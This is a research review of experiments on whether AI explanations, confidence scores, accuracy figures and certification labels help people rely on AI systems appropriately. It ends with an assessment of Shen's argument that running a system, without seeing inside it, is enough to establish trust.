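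On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's answer and confidence score they reached 89%, better than people or the AI alone. When they also saw highlighted words they reached 88%, a difference well within chance. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. Highlights chosen by a person did no better than those chosen by software.

Overall accuracy barely changed because two effects largely cancelled out. On the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This is the pattern that more agreement with the AI would produce, and it means the explanations increased overreliance.

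On the book reviews, however, people with explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most people would have got these cases right on their own, and participants learned after every question whether they had answered correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people grew warier of the AI after seeing it make obvious mistakes. If so, explanations do less harm where users can easily recognise an error, though users also need the least help in those cases.

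The same experiment shows that people's opinions of a system can improve without their decisions improving. On the law school questions, 63% of participants given one kind of explanation said the AI's assistance had been useful, compared with 45% of those given only an answer and a confidence score. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, so a satisfaction survey alone would have given a misleading picture of whether the explanations worked.

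### Models that users can read

The highlighted words were only an estimate of what had influenced the AI, so unfaithful explanations could have caused the poor results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) rules out this cause for its own task, because its experiments used a model simple enough to show in full. The 3,800 participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula that added or subtracted a fixed amount for each feature.

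In the first experiment, some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. Half of each group had a formula that used two features, the floor area and the number of bathrooms, and the other half had one that used eight. This made four groups, and a fifth had no model. The two formulas gave identical rounded predictions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour between the four groups had to come from the presentation. For each apartment, participants with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

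People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. They also said they were slightly more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But in their estimates for ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. Following it more closely would have helped, because on average the model was more accurate than they were.

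The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment the researchers had invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to that inflated price than those who couldn't. The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with a model estimated its price less accurately than people without one, and those who could see the formula did worst. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results.

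These findings complicate Rudin's case for models that people can read directly. The flaw was visible in the formula, and someone who studied it might well have asked how it would price a small apartment with many bathrooms. A person pricing one apartment after another has less reason to ask. A readable model is probably more useful to someone who examines it before anyone uses it than to someone who has to react to each prediction.

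### Why people accept mistakes that come with explanations

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload: people busy reading a formula had less attention left for the apartment. Two further experiments supported this. In one, participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and among them the difference between the visible formula and the black box almost disappeared. When the researchers reexamined the first two experiments, they found that people with the eight-feature formula, who had the most to read, did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices.

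Overload can't fully explain why people overpriced the unusual apartments, because people with a black box did so too. The researchers suspect anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen. Explanations don't cause anchoring, but the visible formula didn't reduce it in these experiments.

People may also take an explanation as a sign of competence. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which listeners were more likely to agree with a claim after someone explained it, even if the explanation was wrong. A person who gives reasons has usually thought about the matter, so giving reasons is some evidence of competence. An explanation is much weaker evidence of competence when it comes from software that produces one with every output, including the wrong ones.

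Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested this idea and another, that explanations lead people to hold the AI responsible for the outcome and so to check it less. They asked 200 people to decide whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. About half also saw SHAP explanations. The original model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until its advice was right only half the time, no better than chance.

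On average, participants gave up about 1.0 correct answers out of 12 to follow wrong advice and corrected only 0.6 wrong answers by following right advice, a net loss of about 0.4 correct answers. Afterwards, everyone rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the result.

The researchers used these ratings to estimate several routes from perceived transparency to following wrong advice. People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent (a coefficient of 0.796), and those who thought it more competent followed more wrong advice (0.265). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect of 0.21. The same calculation for responsibility gives 0.22 (0.664 × 0.327). Apart from these two routes, people who found the AI more transparent followed less wrong advice (−0.26). The three effects add up to 0.17, so overall these people were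 somewhat more likely to follow wrong advice.

This fits the idea that explanations both help people check advice and make them less inclined to do so. But it is weaker evidence about explanations themselves, because the researchers randomly assigned explanations but not perceived transparency. The correlation between seeing an explanation and following wrong advice was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. Participants also gave their ratings after the task, so those who had followed the AI might have called it competent to justify their choice, which would also produce a correlation between ratings and following the AI. The experiment makes the mechanism more plausible but does not establish that explanations trigger it.

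People often can't use an explanation to catch an AI's mistake unless they know how to do the task themselves. If software highlights a shadow on a lung scan as the reason for diagnosing cancer, only someone who can read lung scans can tell whether the shadow supports the diagnosis. Bansal and colleagues also point out that after rejecting the AI's answer, their participants still had to find the right one.

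### Professionals and newer systems

Most of this evidence comes from people doing short online tasks for small payments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants a flat fee regardless of how accurate their estimates were, and no one in any of these experiments made a real decision based on an answer. Doctors and loan officers know more about their work and lose more from a mistake, so they may make better use of explanations. But they are also often short of time, which could lead them to make worse use of explanations.

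The few results from medicine don't settle this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies from the clinician's point of view, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. As with the online participants, nearly all the improvement came from the prediction. Adding the heat map gave about seven more correct readings out of 875, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even this small gain may be partly due to practice, because the surgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

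*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but the experiment included only cases in which the advice was correct. In such cases, anything that makes clinicians agree with the advice more often will raise their accuracy. The result therefore can't show whether these explanations would help clinicians reject a bad recommendation. The researchers acknowledge this limit and recommend that later studies include wrong advice.

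The systems in these experiments are also much simpler than current ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a linear formula, and Bansal and colleagues used a small language model that classified text. Even the 2026 experiment on car prices used a random forest, a much older technique that combines many decision trees. Haag's meta-analysis covers only tasks with set answers, and Atf and Lewis mostly excluded systems that generate text. Someone using a chatbot today reads a fluent argument written for her question, which is more like the law school explanations than a list of highlighted words.

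*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), an early study of language models, found that their explanations conveyed little about how reliable they were. It compared the models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who had read those answers with the models' standard explanations. For each, it measured the gap between confidence and the proportion of answers that were right. If people are 90% sure of a set of answers and 60% are correct, for example, the error is 30 percentage points. The models' confidence was often too high, but it matched their accuracy much better than people's confidence did. On multiple-choice questions, people's errors came mainly from overestimating the models' accuracy.

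That comparison shows that the models held useful information about their own reliability that their explanations left out. It doesn't by itself show that the explanations caused the overconfidence, because people might have been just as confident without them. Language models have become much more accurate since then, which could narrow the gap without making users any better at spotting a wrong answer.

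## Which other kinds of information help people calibrate their trust?

Instead of explaining an answer, a developer can show how confident the system is in it, state how often the system is right, give the user evidence to check, or ask for the user's own answer first. Checkable evidence has the best support, though much of it comes from studies using puzzles. Confidence scores can make people rely on a system more selectively, but this often doesn't make their decisions more accurate. Experiments on asking users to answer first have had conflicting results.

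### Confidence in each answer

Many systems can estimate the chance that a particular answer is right. If the estimates are good, answers with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten. A user could then follow the system when its confidence is high and use her own judgement when it is low.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether seeing a model's confidence scores helps people calibrate their trust in it. The 72 participants used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own prediction and the model's. On these cases, the model was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%. People who saw confidence scores switched to the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them switched about equally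 often at every confidence level.

The scores therefore improved calibration, but final decisions were no more accurate, probably because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. When a model is 55% confident, overruling it helps only if the user would be right more than 55% of the time, and these participants weren't. Some of them knew the person's marital status, which the model lacked, but this made no clear difference. In a follow-up, nine people saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The chart improved neither calibration nor accuracy, though nine people are too few to show much.

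Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) got a more favourable result with meal planning for diabetes in *Engaging with AI*. The 18 people who saw confidence levels became significantly more accurate (p = 0.004), and their reported trust did not change significantly. But participants answered each question first by themselves, then with the AI's answer, then with the added information. No group saw only the AI's answers throughout, so some of the gain may have come from having another attempt.

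Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of showing people an AI's confidence and showing them explanations in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 100 people difficult visual puzzles that involved finding the missing panel of a pattern. People working alone solved 24.6%. The four groups with AI advice solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the differences between those four could easily be due to chance. The group that saw the AI's probability for every option scored highest, but only matched the AI's own 60%. That group corrected 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 16.2% for people who read a language model's explanations. This difference is suggestive at best, because the overall test across the four groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

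The researchers also calculated how software would have scored using the same probabilities. A rule that accepted the AI's answer when its first choice was much more probable than its second, and otherwise kept the person's answer, would have scored 69.5%. This suggests that the probabilities held information that people were not using, but the researchers calculated the score afterwards from existing answers, so the rule still needs a test on new people.

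### A stated accuracy figure

An overall accuracy figure can help a user decide whether a system is generally better than she is at a task, but not which of its answers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which people trusted a model more after seeing that its accuracy was high. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, people shown the model's high accuracy accepted more of its answers, both right and wrong. Their scores still rose because the model was much better at the task than they were.

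People may also make too little use of an accuracy figure. In a smaller experiment with the same kind of visual puzzle, Cohen and colleagues told 27 participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Participants were right on 37.0% of puzzles before seeing the AI's answers and 49.8% afterwards. If the 76% held for these puzzles, they would have done far better by accepting all of its answers. Every participant saw the figure, so the experiment can't show how much difference it made.

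To use the figure well, people also need to know how good they are at the task. In the same experiment, the odds that a participant would adopt a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42% for each extra point of self-confidence on a five-point scale. This is sensible only if the participant's confidence is justified. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation based on a series of experiments, concludes that people may rely too much on an AI if they misjudge its competence, and too little if they misjudge their own. One possible remedy is to show users their own record next to the AI's. When Chen and colleagues tried this with 18 people, accuracy did not improve significantly (p = 0.092).

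### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. In its main example, a maze, finding the way out is slow, but anyone can trace a finished path and see whether it crosses a wall. The path can be checked even if the software found the exit some other way, so an explanation need not be faithful to the software's reasoning to serve this purpose. By contrast, a perfectly faithful list of the factors behind a prediction that a defendant will reoffend gives a judge no way to check the prediction.

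Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all of those, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, people with AI beat both only three times, and in those three cases they also did so without explanations. The difference is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, already knowing the results of the experiments.

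Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people who receive an AI's answer can accept it without checking, check it or do the task themselves, and that they tend to choose whichever seems most worthwhile. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking the answer take much less effort than redoing the task.

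In an invented example, a right answer earns the user £1 and the AI is right 80% of the time. She values the effort of solving a maze herself at 40p if it is hard and 5p if it is easy. Checking a path drawn on the maze takes 5p worth of effort if the maze is hard and 4p if it is easy, while following written directions through the hard maze takes 30p worth. If she finds that the AI is wrong, she must then solve the maze as well. To keep the sums simple, she never makes a mistake herself. The table shows her average gain in pence after subtracting the effort.

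| Situation | Accept unread | Solve it herself | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, answer only | 80 | 60 | – |
| Hard maze, written directions | 80 | 60 | 62 |
| Hard maze, drawn path | 80 | 60 | 87 |
| Easy maze, drawn path | 80 | 95 | 95 |

On the hard maze, only the drawn path makes checking worthwhile for her. On the easy maze, she has no reason to accept the answer without checking it, whether or not she gets an explanation. If a right answer paid £5, even solving the hard maze herself would be worth £4.60, while accepting the answer without checking it would be worth £4.00.

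Vasconcelos and colleagues found much the same pattern in five experiments, in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. A drawn path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes but not on the smallest. The researchers had also predicted an effect on medium mazes, but found no clear one. Written directions did no better than the answer alone. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. When the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

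Mazes are an unusually favourable case, because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a path that visibly crossed a wall. A wrong diagnosis doesn't come with such a visible error. Fok and Weld believe that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. The experiment on apartment prices fits this view, since seeing the whole formula didn't make it easier to find out what an apartment was worth.

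### Reasons and evidence in language-model answers

A language model can write out an argument that the reader can check against the question. Cohen and colleagues tested this by giving 80 people questions from the law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

| Help given | Accuracy | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
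| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations were the only group to do better than the AI alone. They accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, so the gain did not come just from agreeing more often. The expert explanations, taken from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, had brought no significant gain there either. Perhaps the newer explanations made the logic easier to follow. Comparing an argument with the text of a question is easier than matching a verbal description to a visual pattern, which would explain why similar explanations did not help with the puzzles.

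This result needs replicating, because each group had only 20 people, who answered ten questions each. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, so at least one of them is probably a mistake. Even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments for experienced players who wanted to win. The 23 players formed teams with AI systems built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%.

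Players switched from a wrong answer to a right one 12% more often when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not vary the explanations at random. Explanations that cited clues may also have been better in other ways, or the questions may have been easier.

The players also favoured explanations with features that only looked like evidence. The presence of quotations was one of the best predictors of which explanation they would choose. The best predictors of a right answer were coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question, as rated by another language model. Grounding in evidence was the only feature near the top in predicting both the players' choices and right answers. Adding quotations or sources to an answer could win trust without making the answer any easier to check.

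Confidence scores were little help when the two AI systems disagreed. Asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. One of the researchers noted from video recordings what teams relied on when they revised an answer, and teams that relied on confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time. The scores came from systems built by different people, so 90% from one didn't necessarily mean the same as 90% from another.

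Teams relied far more often on agreement between their AI teammates. This helps if the systems tend to make different mistakes, but it can mislead people when both systems make the same one. When both systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer of their own more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall.

### Answering before seeing the advice

A developer can also change when people see the AI's advice. People who have to answer first can't just copy the AI, and they have a reason to look again if its answer differs from theirs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach and two other ways of making people think: a 30-second wait for the advice, and a button they had to click to see it. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour.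 The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the three forced-thinking designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice and its explanation at once. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%, but people with no AI chose it 49% of the time on the same meals. For the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance was 26% with forced thinking and 30% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy over all the questions was about the same, and Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing people to think also made them reject more good advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the results support making people think, but not specifically asking them to answer first.

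In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested answering first on its own and found that it increased overreliance. Their 298 participants imagined working in a university support office and predicted which students would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 73% of the time. Answering first multiplied the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 1.6 (a coefficient of 0.46, p = 0.001). The researchers suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. The AI was wrong on only four of the 15 students, so one or two unusual cases could have strongly affected the result. Participants also earned nothing extra for being right.

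The two studies may have reached different results partly because the AI's answers were easier to check in one of them. In the meal experiment, the AI made mistakes by failing to recognise an ingredient visible in the picture, so someone who stopped to think had a fair chance of noticing. In the other study, nothing on the screen could settle whether a student would graduate. People in the study of diabetes meals also answered first, but when they had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer 94 times out of 203. Professionals may be more likely to keep their own answers. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had given their own reading first.

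This is also a problem for researchers, because participants in most studies of appropriate reliance give their own answer before seeing the advice. If answering first changes how readily people accept wrong advice, the usual way of measuring reliance also alters it. Spillner and colleagues found a similar problem with reported trust. When people answered first, trust ratings were higher with explanations than without (3.34 against 3.20 on a five-point scale), but when they saw the advice immediately, ratings were lower with explanations (3.09 against 3.25). Experiments in which people answer first may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond to software that shows its advice straight away.

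### Do guarantees make people trust the right systems?

Behavioural guarantees should be judged by the same standard as explanations: whether they improve calibration or only raise trust. A researcher could test this by having people use good and bad systems, giving half of the people accurate information about each system, and checking whether the information widens the gap between reliance on the good systems and reliance on the bad ones.

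Accuracy statements probably help people somewhat in choosing between systems. If the figures are true, a worse system will have a lower one, and people trust a model more when its stated accuracy is high. But an overall figure gives little help to someone who has already chosen a system and has to judge its next answer.

The evidence for certification labels is weaker. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland and interviewed 12 others for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. Survey participants rated their trust in AI for tasks such as planning a route or diagnosing an illness, before and after seeing a label. The label significantly increased their trust and their willingness to use the AI, especially when the stakes were high.

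The study did not measure whether people trusted the right systems, because it did not compare systems that deserved the label with systems that did not. The label was real and was awarded after independent audits against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. But the reliability criteria covered matters such as keeping the service running. One interviewee suggested adding a requirement that the AI be right 99% of the time, not 80%. People became more willing to accept an AI's diagnosis after seeing the label, even though it did not certify how often the diagnoses were correct.

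Labels don't always raise trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites an experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues that found no evidence of an increase. One proposed explanation is that labels matter most for moderately trustworthy systems, because people have already made up their minds about very good and very bad ones.

None of these experiments tested whether calibration improves when people read a model fact sheet, a document in which a developer describes what a model is for and how well it performed in tests. A sheet that listed a model's weak spots might improve calibration more than a single accuracy figure does. A radiologist who reads that her software often fails on scans of infants knows which of its answers to doubt. Zhang and colleagues recommended in 2020 that researchers test descriptions of this kind.

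The trivia tournaments come closest to measuring whether people can pick out the better systems. Before each round, teams chose their AI teammates, which they knew only by nicknames and past play. Systems chosen earlier tended to earn more points, with a correlation of 0.76 in person and 0.57 online, though each figure is based on only eight systems and the online one could be due to chance. Teams could also silence an AI teammate during a game, and eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so, although they usually acted later than was best. Gor and colleagues gave them no accuracy figures, labels or fact sheets. The players learned from watching the systems succeed and fail, and they got the correct answer within minutes, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

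## How does the argument that behaviour is enough work?

Shen argues that the kind of evidence the trivia players got from watching systems work is enough in general. According to the full title of his preprint, interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while being able to run the system is both. His claim is about whether people can establish that a system deserves trust, not about how they feel about depending on it.

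### The contract and the score

"I trust this software" is incomplete until the speaker adds what she trusts it to do. Shen took this idea from Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), who argued in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that all trust in AI is trust that a system will keep some contract, and people must make the contract explicit. They credited the underlying idea to the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant, who analysed trust in terms of commitments.

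The cases in one of Shen's contracts might be all adult chest X-rays at one hospital. The tasks measure what the system does with those cases, such as the share it classifies correctly. The success rule turns the measurements into a yes or no, for example "yes, if the share is at least 85%". Tasks can also measure fairness, privacy or running time, so the same system may meet one contract and fail another.

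The choice of test cases can matter a great deal. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time overall but more often for some groups of applicants. A loan officer who knew which groups those were could reasonably trust the model more for those applicants. The researchers use the example to show what an explanation can add, but a tester who measured the model's accuracy for each group separately would find the same pattern.

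Shen defines a system's trustworthiness score as the probability that it will succeed on the contract, given the behaviour certificates a person has:

score = P(success on the contract | behaviour certificates)

The score is a person's estimate of how trustworthy a system is. It changes as she receives more certificates, even though the system's actual trustworthiness stays the same while she tests it, and a colleague with different certificates may reach a different score. The score also doesn't reflect how badly a system fails. A system with 84% accuracy breaks a contract that requires 85%, just as one with 40% does. Shen therefore expects people to weigh the scores for several contracts against the consequences of failure before deciding how far to let a system act alone.

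### Behaviour certificates

The table gives three of Shen's behaviour certificates in plainer words.

| Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The model's average error was 1.2 on cases withheld from training | Its average error will be 1.2 on further cases of the same kind |
| The network has no information about the order of its inputs and averages over them at the end | Its output is the same whatever the order |
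| The model misclassifies a rotated copy of an image that it gets right the normal way up | It will probably misclassify other rotated images |

The first two certificates could come from records of how developers built and trained the model, but the third requires running the finished model. For Shen, the strongest evidence comes from running a system on the exact cases and tasks in the contract. Where that isn't possible, people have to infer its behaviour from other cases.

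He grades certificates from 1 to 5 on three qualities. Correctness is how well the conclusion follows from the evidence, relevance is how much the conclusion bears on the contract, and understandability is how easily people can follow the evidence and the conclusion. A certificate backed by a mathematical proof might score 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 for each of the others, while one backed by a test on withheld cases might score 4 on all three. The certificate about input order, for example, may be beyond doubt, but it is almost useless to a radiologist who wants to know how many fractures the software will miss.

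These grades are only illustrations, and Shen offers no rule for turning them into a probability, so two careful people could agree on every grade and still disagree about the score. The framework does at least let them find where they disagree, because they can ask each other whether they doubt the evidence, the conclusion or its relevance.

### Hospital A and hospital B

Suppose hospital B wants software that reads X-rays with at least 85% accuracy, and a developer reports that its software read 950 out of 1,000 correctly at hospital A. How much this result should raise confidence that the software will reach 85% at hospital B depends on how similar the two hospitals are, which the result doesn't measure.

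Hospital B therefore tests the software on a random sample of 100 of its own scans, and it gets 80 right. Suppose the tester had started with a flat prior, meaning that she considered every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely. Her estimate of the true accuracy is now roughly a bell curve centred on 80%. Its standard deviation is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, which is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The required 85% is 1.25 standard deviations above the centre, and about 11% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The software still has roughly a one-in-ten chance of meeting the contract. (The bell curve is an approximation; an exact calculation gives about 7%.)

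| Right answers at hospital B | Standard deviation | Trustworthiness score |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 4.0 points | 11% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 1.3 points | Under 0.01% |
| 87 of 100 | 3.4 points | 72% |
| 870 of 1,000 | 1.1 points | 97% |

If the software gets 800 out of 1,000 right, its observed accuracy is the same, but it almost certainly doesn't meet the contract. If it gets 870 right, the tester can be fairly confident that it meets the contract. She doesn't need to know how the software works in either case.

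She does need a good test. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust based on behaviour as essentially trust in the evaluation scheme, and they list three assumptions behind it: the test data are correct and representative, conditions don't change much afterwards, and the measure captures what the contract is for. The 85% contract may well fail on the third. If only one patient in ten has a fracture, software that clears everybody is right 90% of the time and meets the contract while missing every fracture. The hospital would need a separate contract for the share of fractures found.

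The two hospitals have real counterparts. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, the NIH Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. The chance that the model would rank a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it was 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

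Part of the reason was that about 34% of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH scans. Ranking scans by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the combined data, and another network could identify a scan's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the training data so that pneumonia was equally common in both systems, the model did about as well in Indiana as on scans from its own hospitals. They reached this diagnosis largely by changing the training data and measuring the results. This supports Shen's view that developers can find and fix faults without seeing inside a model, although a hospital that buys finished software can't retrain it this way.

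The loss of accuracy at a new site is often smaller, but it is hard to predict. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed six studies of AI for reading scans and found that a summary measure of accuracy typically fell by only about 0.03. But in one of the six, software for finding neck fractures correctly cleared 94% of uninjured patients in its original tests and only 70% in a group of older trauma patients, though it found about the same share of fractures in both. In *External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models*, every model for predicting heart complications after surgery underestimated the risk at a second institution, where 49% of operations were emergencies, compared with 16% at the first.

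The certificate that hospital B needs often doesn't exist. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies of AI for kidney disease and found only 21 that had tested a model at another site or on an independent group of patients. For 136 of the 169 studies, the reviewers could not clearly identify any independent test.

### Four levels of access

To compare running a system with understanding it, Shen distinguishes four levels of access.

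| Level | What the person can do | Questions she can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She doesn't know the model exists | None |
| 1 | She knows about it but has little or no chance to run it | What do its inputs and outputs look like? |
| 2 | She can run it at will but can't see inside | How well does it do on any task and any data? |
| 3 | She can run it at will and see inside | What has it learned, and how does it decide? |

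The same person can have different levels of access to different models. Shen notes that users of Google Translate can run it whenever they like, but may not know that the same company's advertising models are making decisions about them. He also requires answers at each level to be accurate, so a heat map that misrepresents the network doesn't give a radiologist level 3 insight, even if it appears to show the network's inner workings.

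### Why running a system could be enough

The argument starts from the premise that to trust a system is to judge that it will probably keep a contract. A contract is only about what the system does on certain cases. Someone with level 2 access can run the system on any cases she has and measure what it does, so she can gather the evidence for her judgement. The argument concludes that level 3 is unnecessary. Shen claims only that such a person can evaluate the system, and the tests may show that it deserves no trust.

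Shen says this conclusion follows directly from his definitions. It does, so the argument depends on whether the definitions are right, especially the claim that a contract is only about behaviour. A person may want her lender to decide for good reasons as well as reach the right decisions, and his definition of a contract leaves that out. The definition still fits many uses well. Doctors, for example, depend on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and some philosophers have defended this kind of reliance on a good track record.

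### Why inspection alone often isn't enough

Shen's other argument imagines someone who can see inside a system but can't run it. This is rare in practice, but it separates what understanding contributes from what testing contributes. He accepts that inspection may be enough for a simple model with a simple contract. An applicant can read a short scorecard and work out what it will do with her form. (She is arguably running it by hand, which makes this a slightly awkward example of inspection alone.)

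He claims that inspection becomes less adequate as models and contracts grow more complex and the stakes rise. Programmers test their code even after reading it carefully, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth warned readers about bugs in code that he had proved correct but not tried. Regulators likewise expect clinical trials of a drug, however convincing the theory behind it.

Shen also appeals to results in mathematical logic, according to which some questions about a program's behaviour can be answered only by running it. This argument is weaker than the comparison with drug trials, because running a program can't settle all such questions either. A program that hasn't stopped after a year might still stop tomorrow. But even the comparison supports a more modest conclusion than the one in the preprint's title, which says without qualification that running a system is necessary. In the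 text, Shen claims this only "on many real problems".

Later work on auditing supports this half of the argument. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compared what auditors could learn from a system's training data, its training procedure, its general design and the finished model. The first three don't settle how the system will behave, because developers can use the same data or design and end up with models that behave differently. Only access to the finished model gives evidence about the system people will use. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need at least the ability to run the model. They compare running it to crash-testing a car, and having access to its internal numbers to being able to inspect every part as well.

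Cen and Alur accept the other half, but with exceptions. Crash tests can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and a court may need to know both. Shen could fairly reply that these questions are about people, not the system, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a product may also need to answer them.

### Enough in principle

Shen says that running a system is sufficient "in principle" but acknowledges that it can take enormous effort in practice. Much of the disagreement with him is about that effort. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it fully by running it. Even a 20-by-20 image with only black and white pixels has more than 10^120 possible versions. Auditors therefore have to guess which inputs are worth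 trying, and their guesses affect the results. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the system's answers on them without fixing the underlying fault.

The number of possible inputs matters much less when checking some contracts than others. Hospital B needed only a random sample of 1,000 scans to get a good estimate of average accuracy, however many different scans are possible. A contract that forbids a rare but disastrous error is much harder to check, because a random sample may contain no case that triggers the error.

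Random sampling is also of little use when the cases in use differ from those in the test. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that developers test on data with hardly any snow, but that a customer then drives mostly in snow. A tester with Level 2 access can choose snowy roads, but only if she thinks of snow. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) presents a theorem that two models can get identical results on every prediction test and still behave differently once conditions change.

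Casper and colleagues want auditors to have access to a model's internal numbers partly to search for failures more efficiently. Software can use these numbers to calculate which small changes to an input would push the output towards an error, and the auditor can then run the altered input to check whether the error occurs. She doesn't have to understand how the model works. She has no obvious place in Shen's levels, because she can see inside the model but has no insight into what it has learned. The strongest practical argument against relying on black-box access is therefore only partly an argument for understanding the model.

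### Contracts that nobody can write down

The argument also depends on a contract precise enough to measure. Shen holds that such a contract can express every problem of trust in an AI system. He admits that ethical principles are hard to turn into measurements, but answers that people should work harder at it.

This can be difficult when the contract concerns fairness. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from one town would repay a loan, and 30 of 100 from another. A perfect system approves exactly those who would repay, so it makes no errors. It meets a contract that requires equal error rates but breaks one that requires equal approval rates, because it approves 60% of applicants from one town and 30% from the other. Any system that approved equal numbers from both towns would make at least 30 wrong decisions. Testing can establish which contract a system meets, but someone still has to choose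 between them. Jacovi and colleagues similarly argue that each formal measure captures one aspect of fairness and that no system can satisfy all of them.

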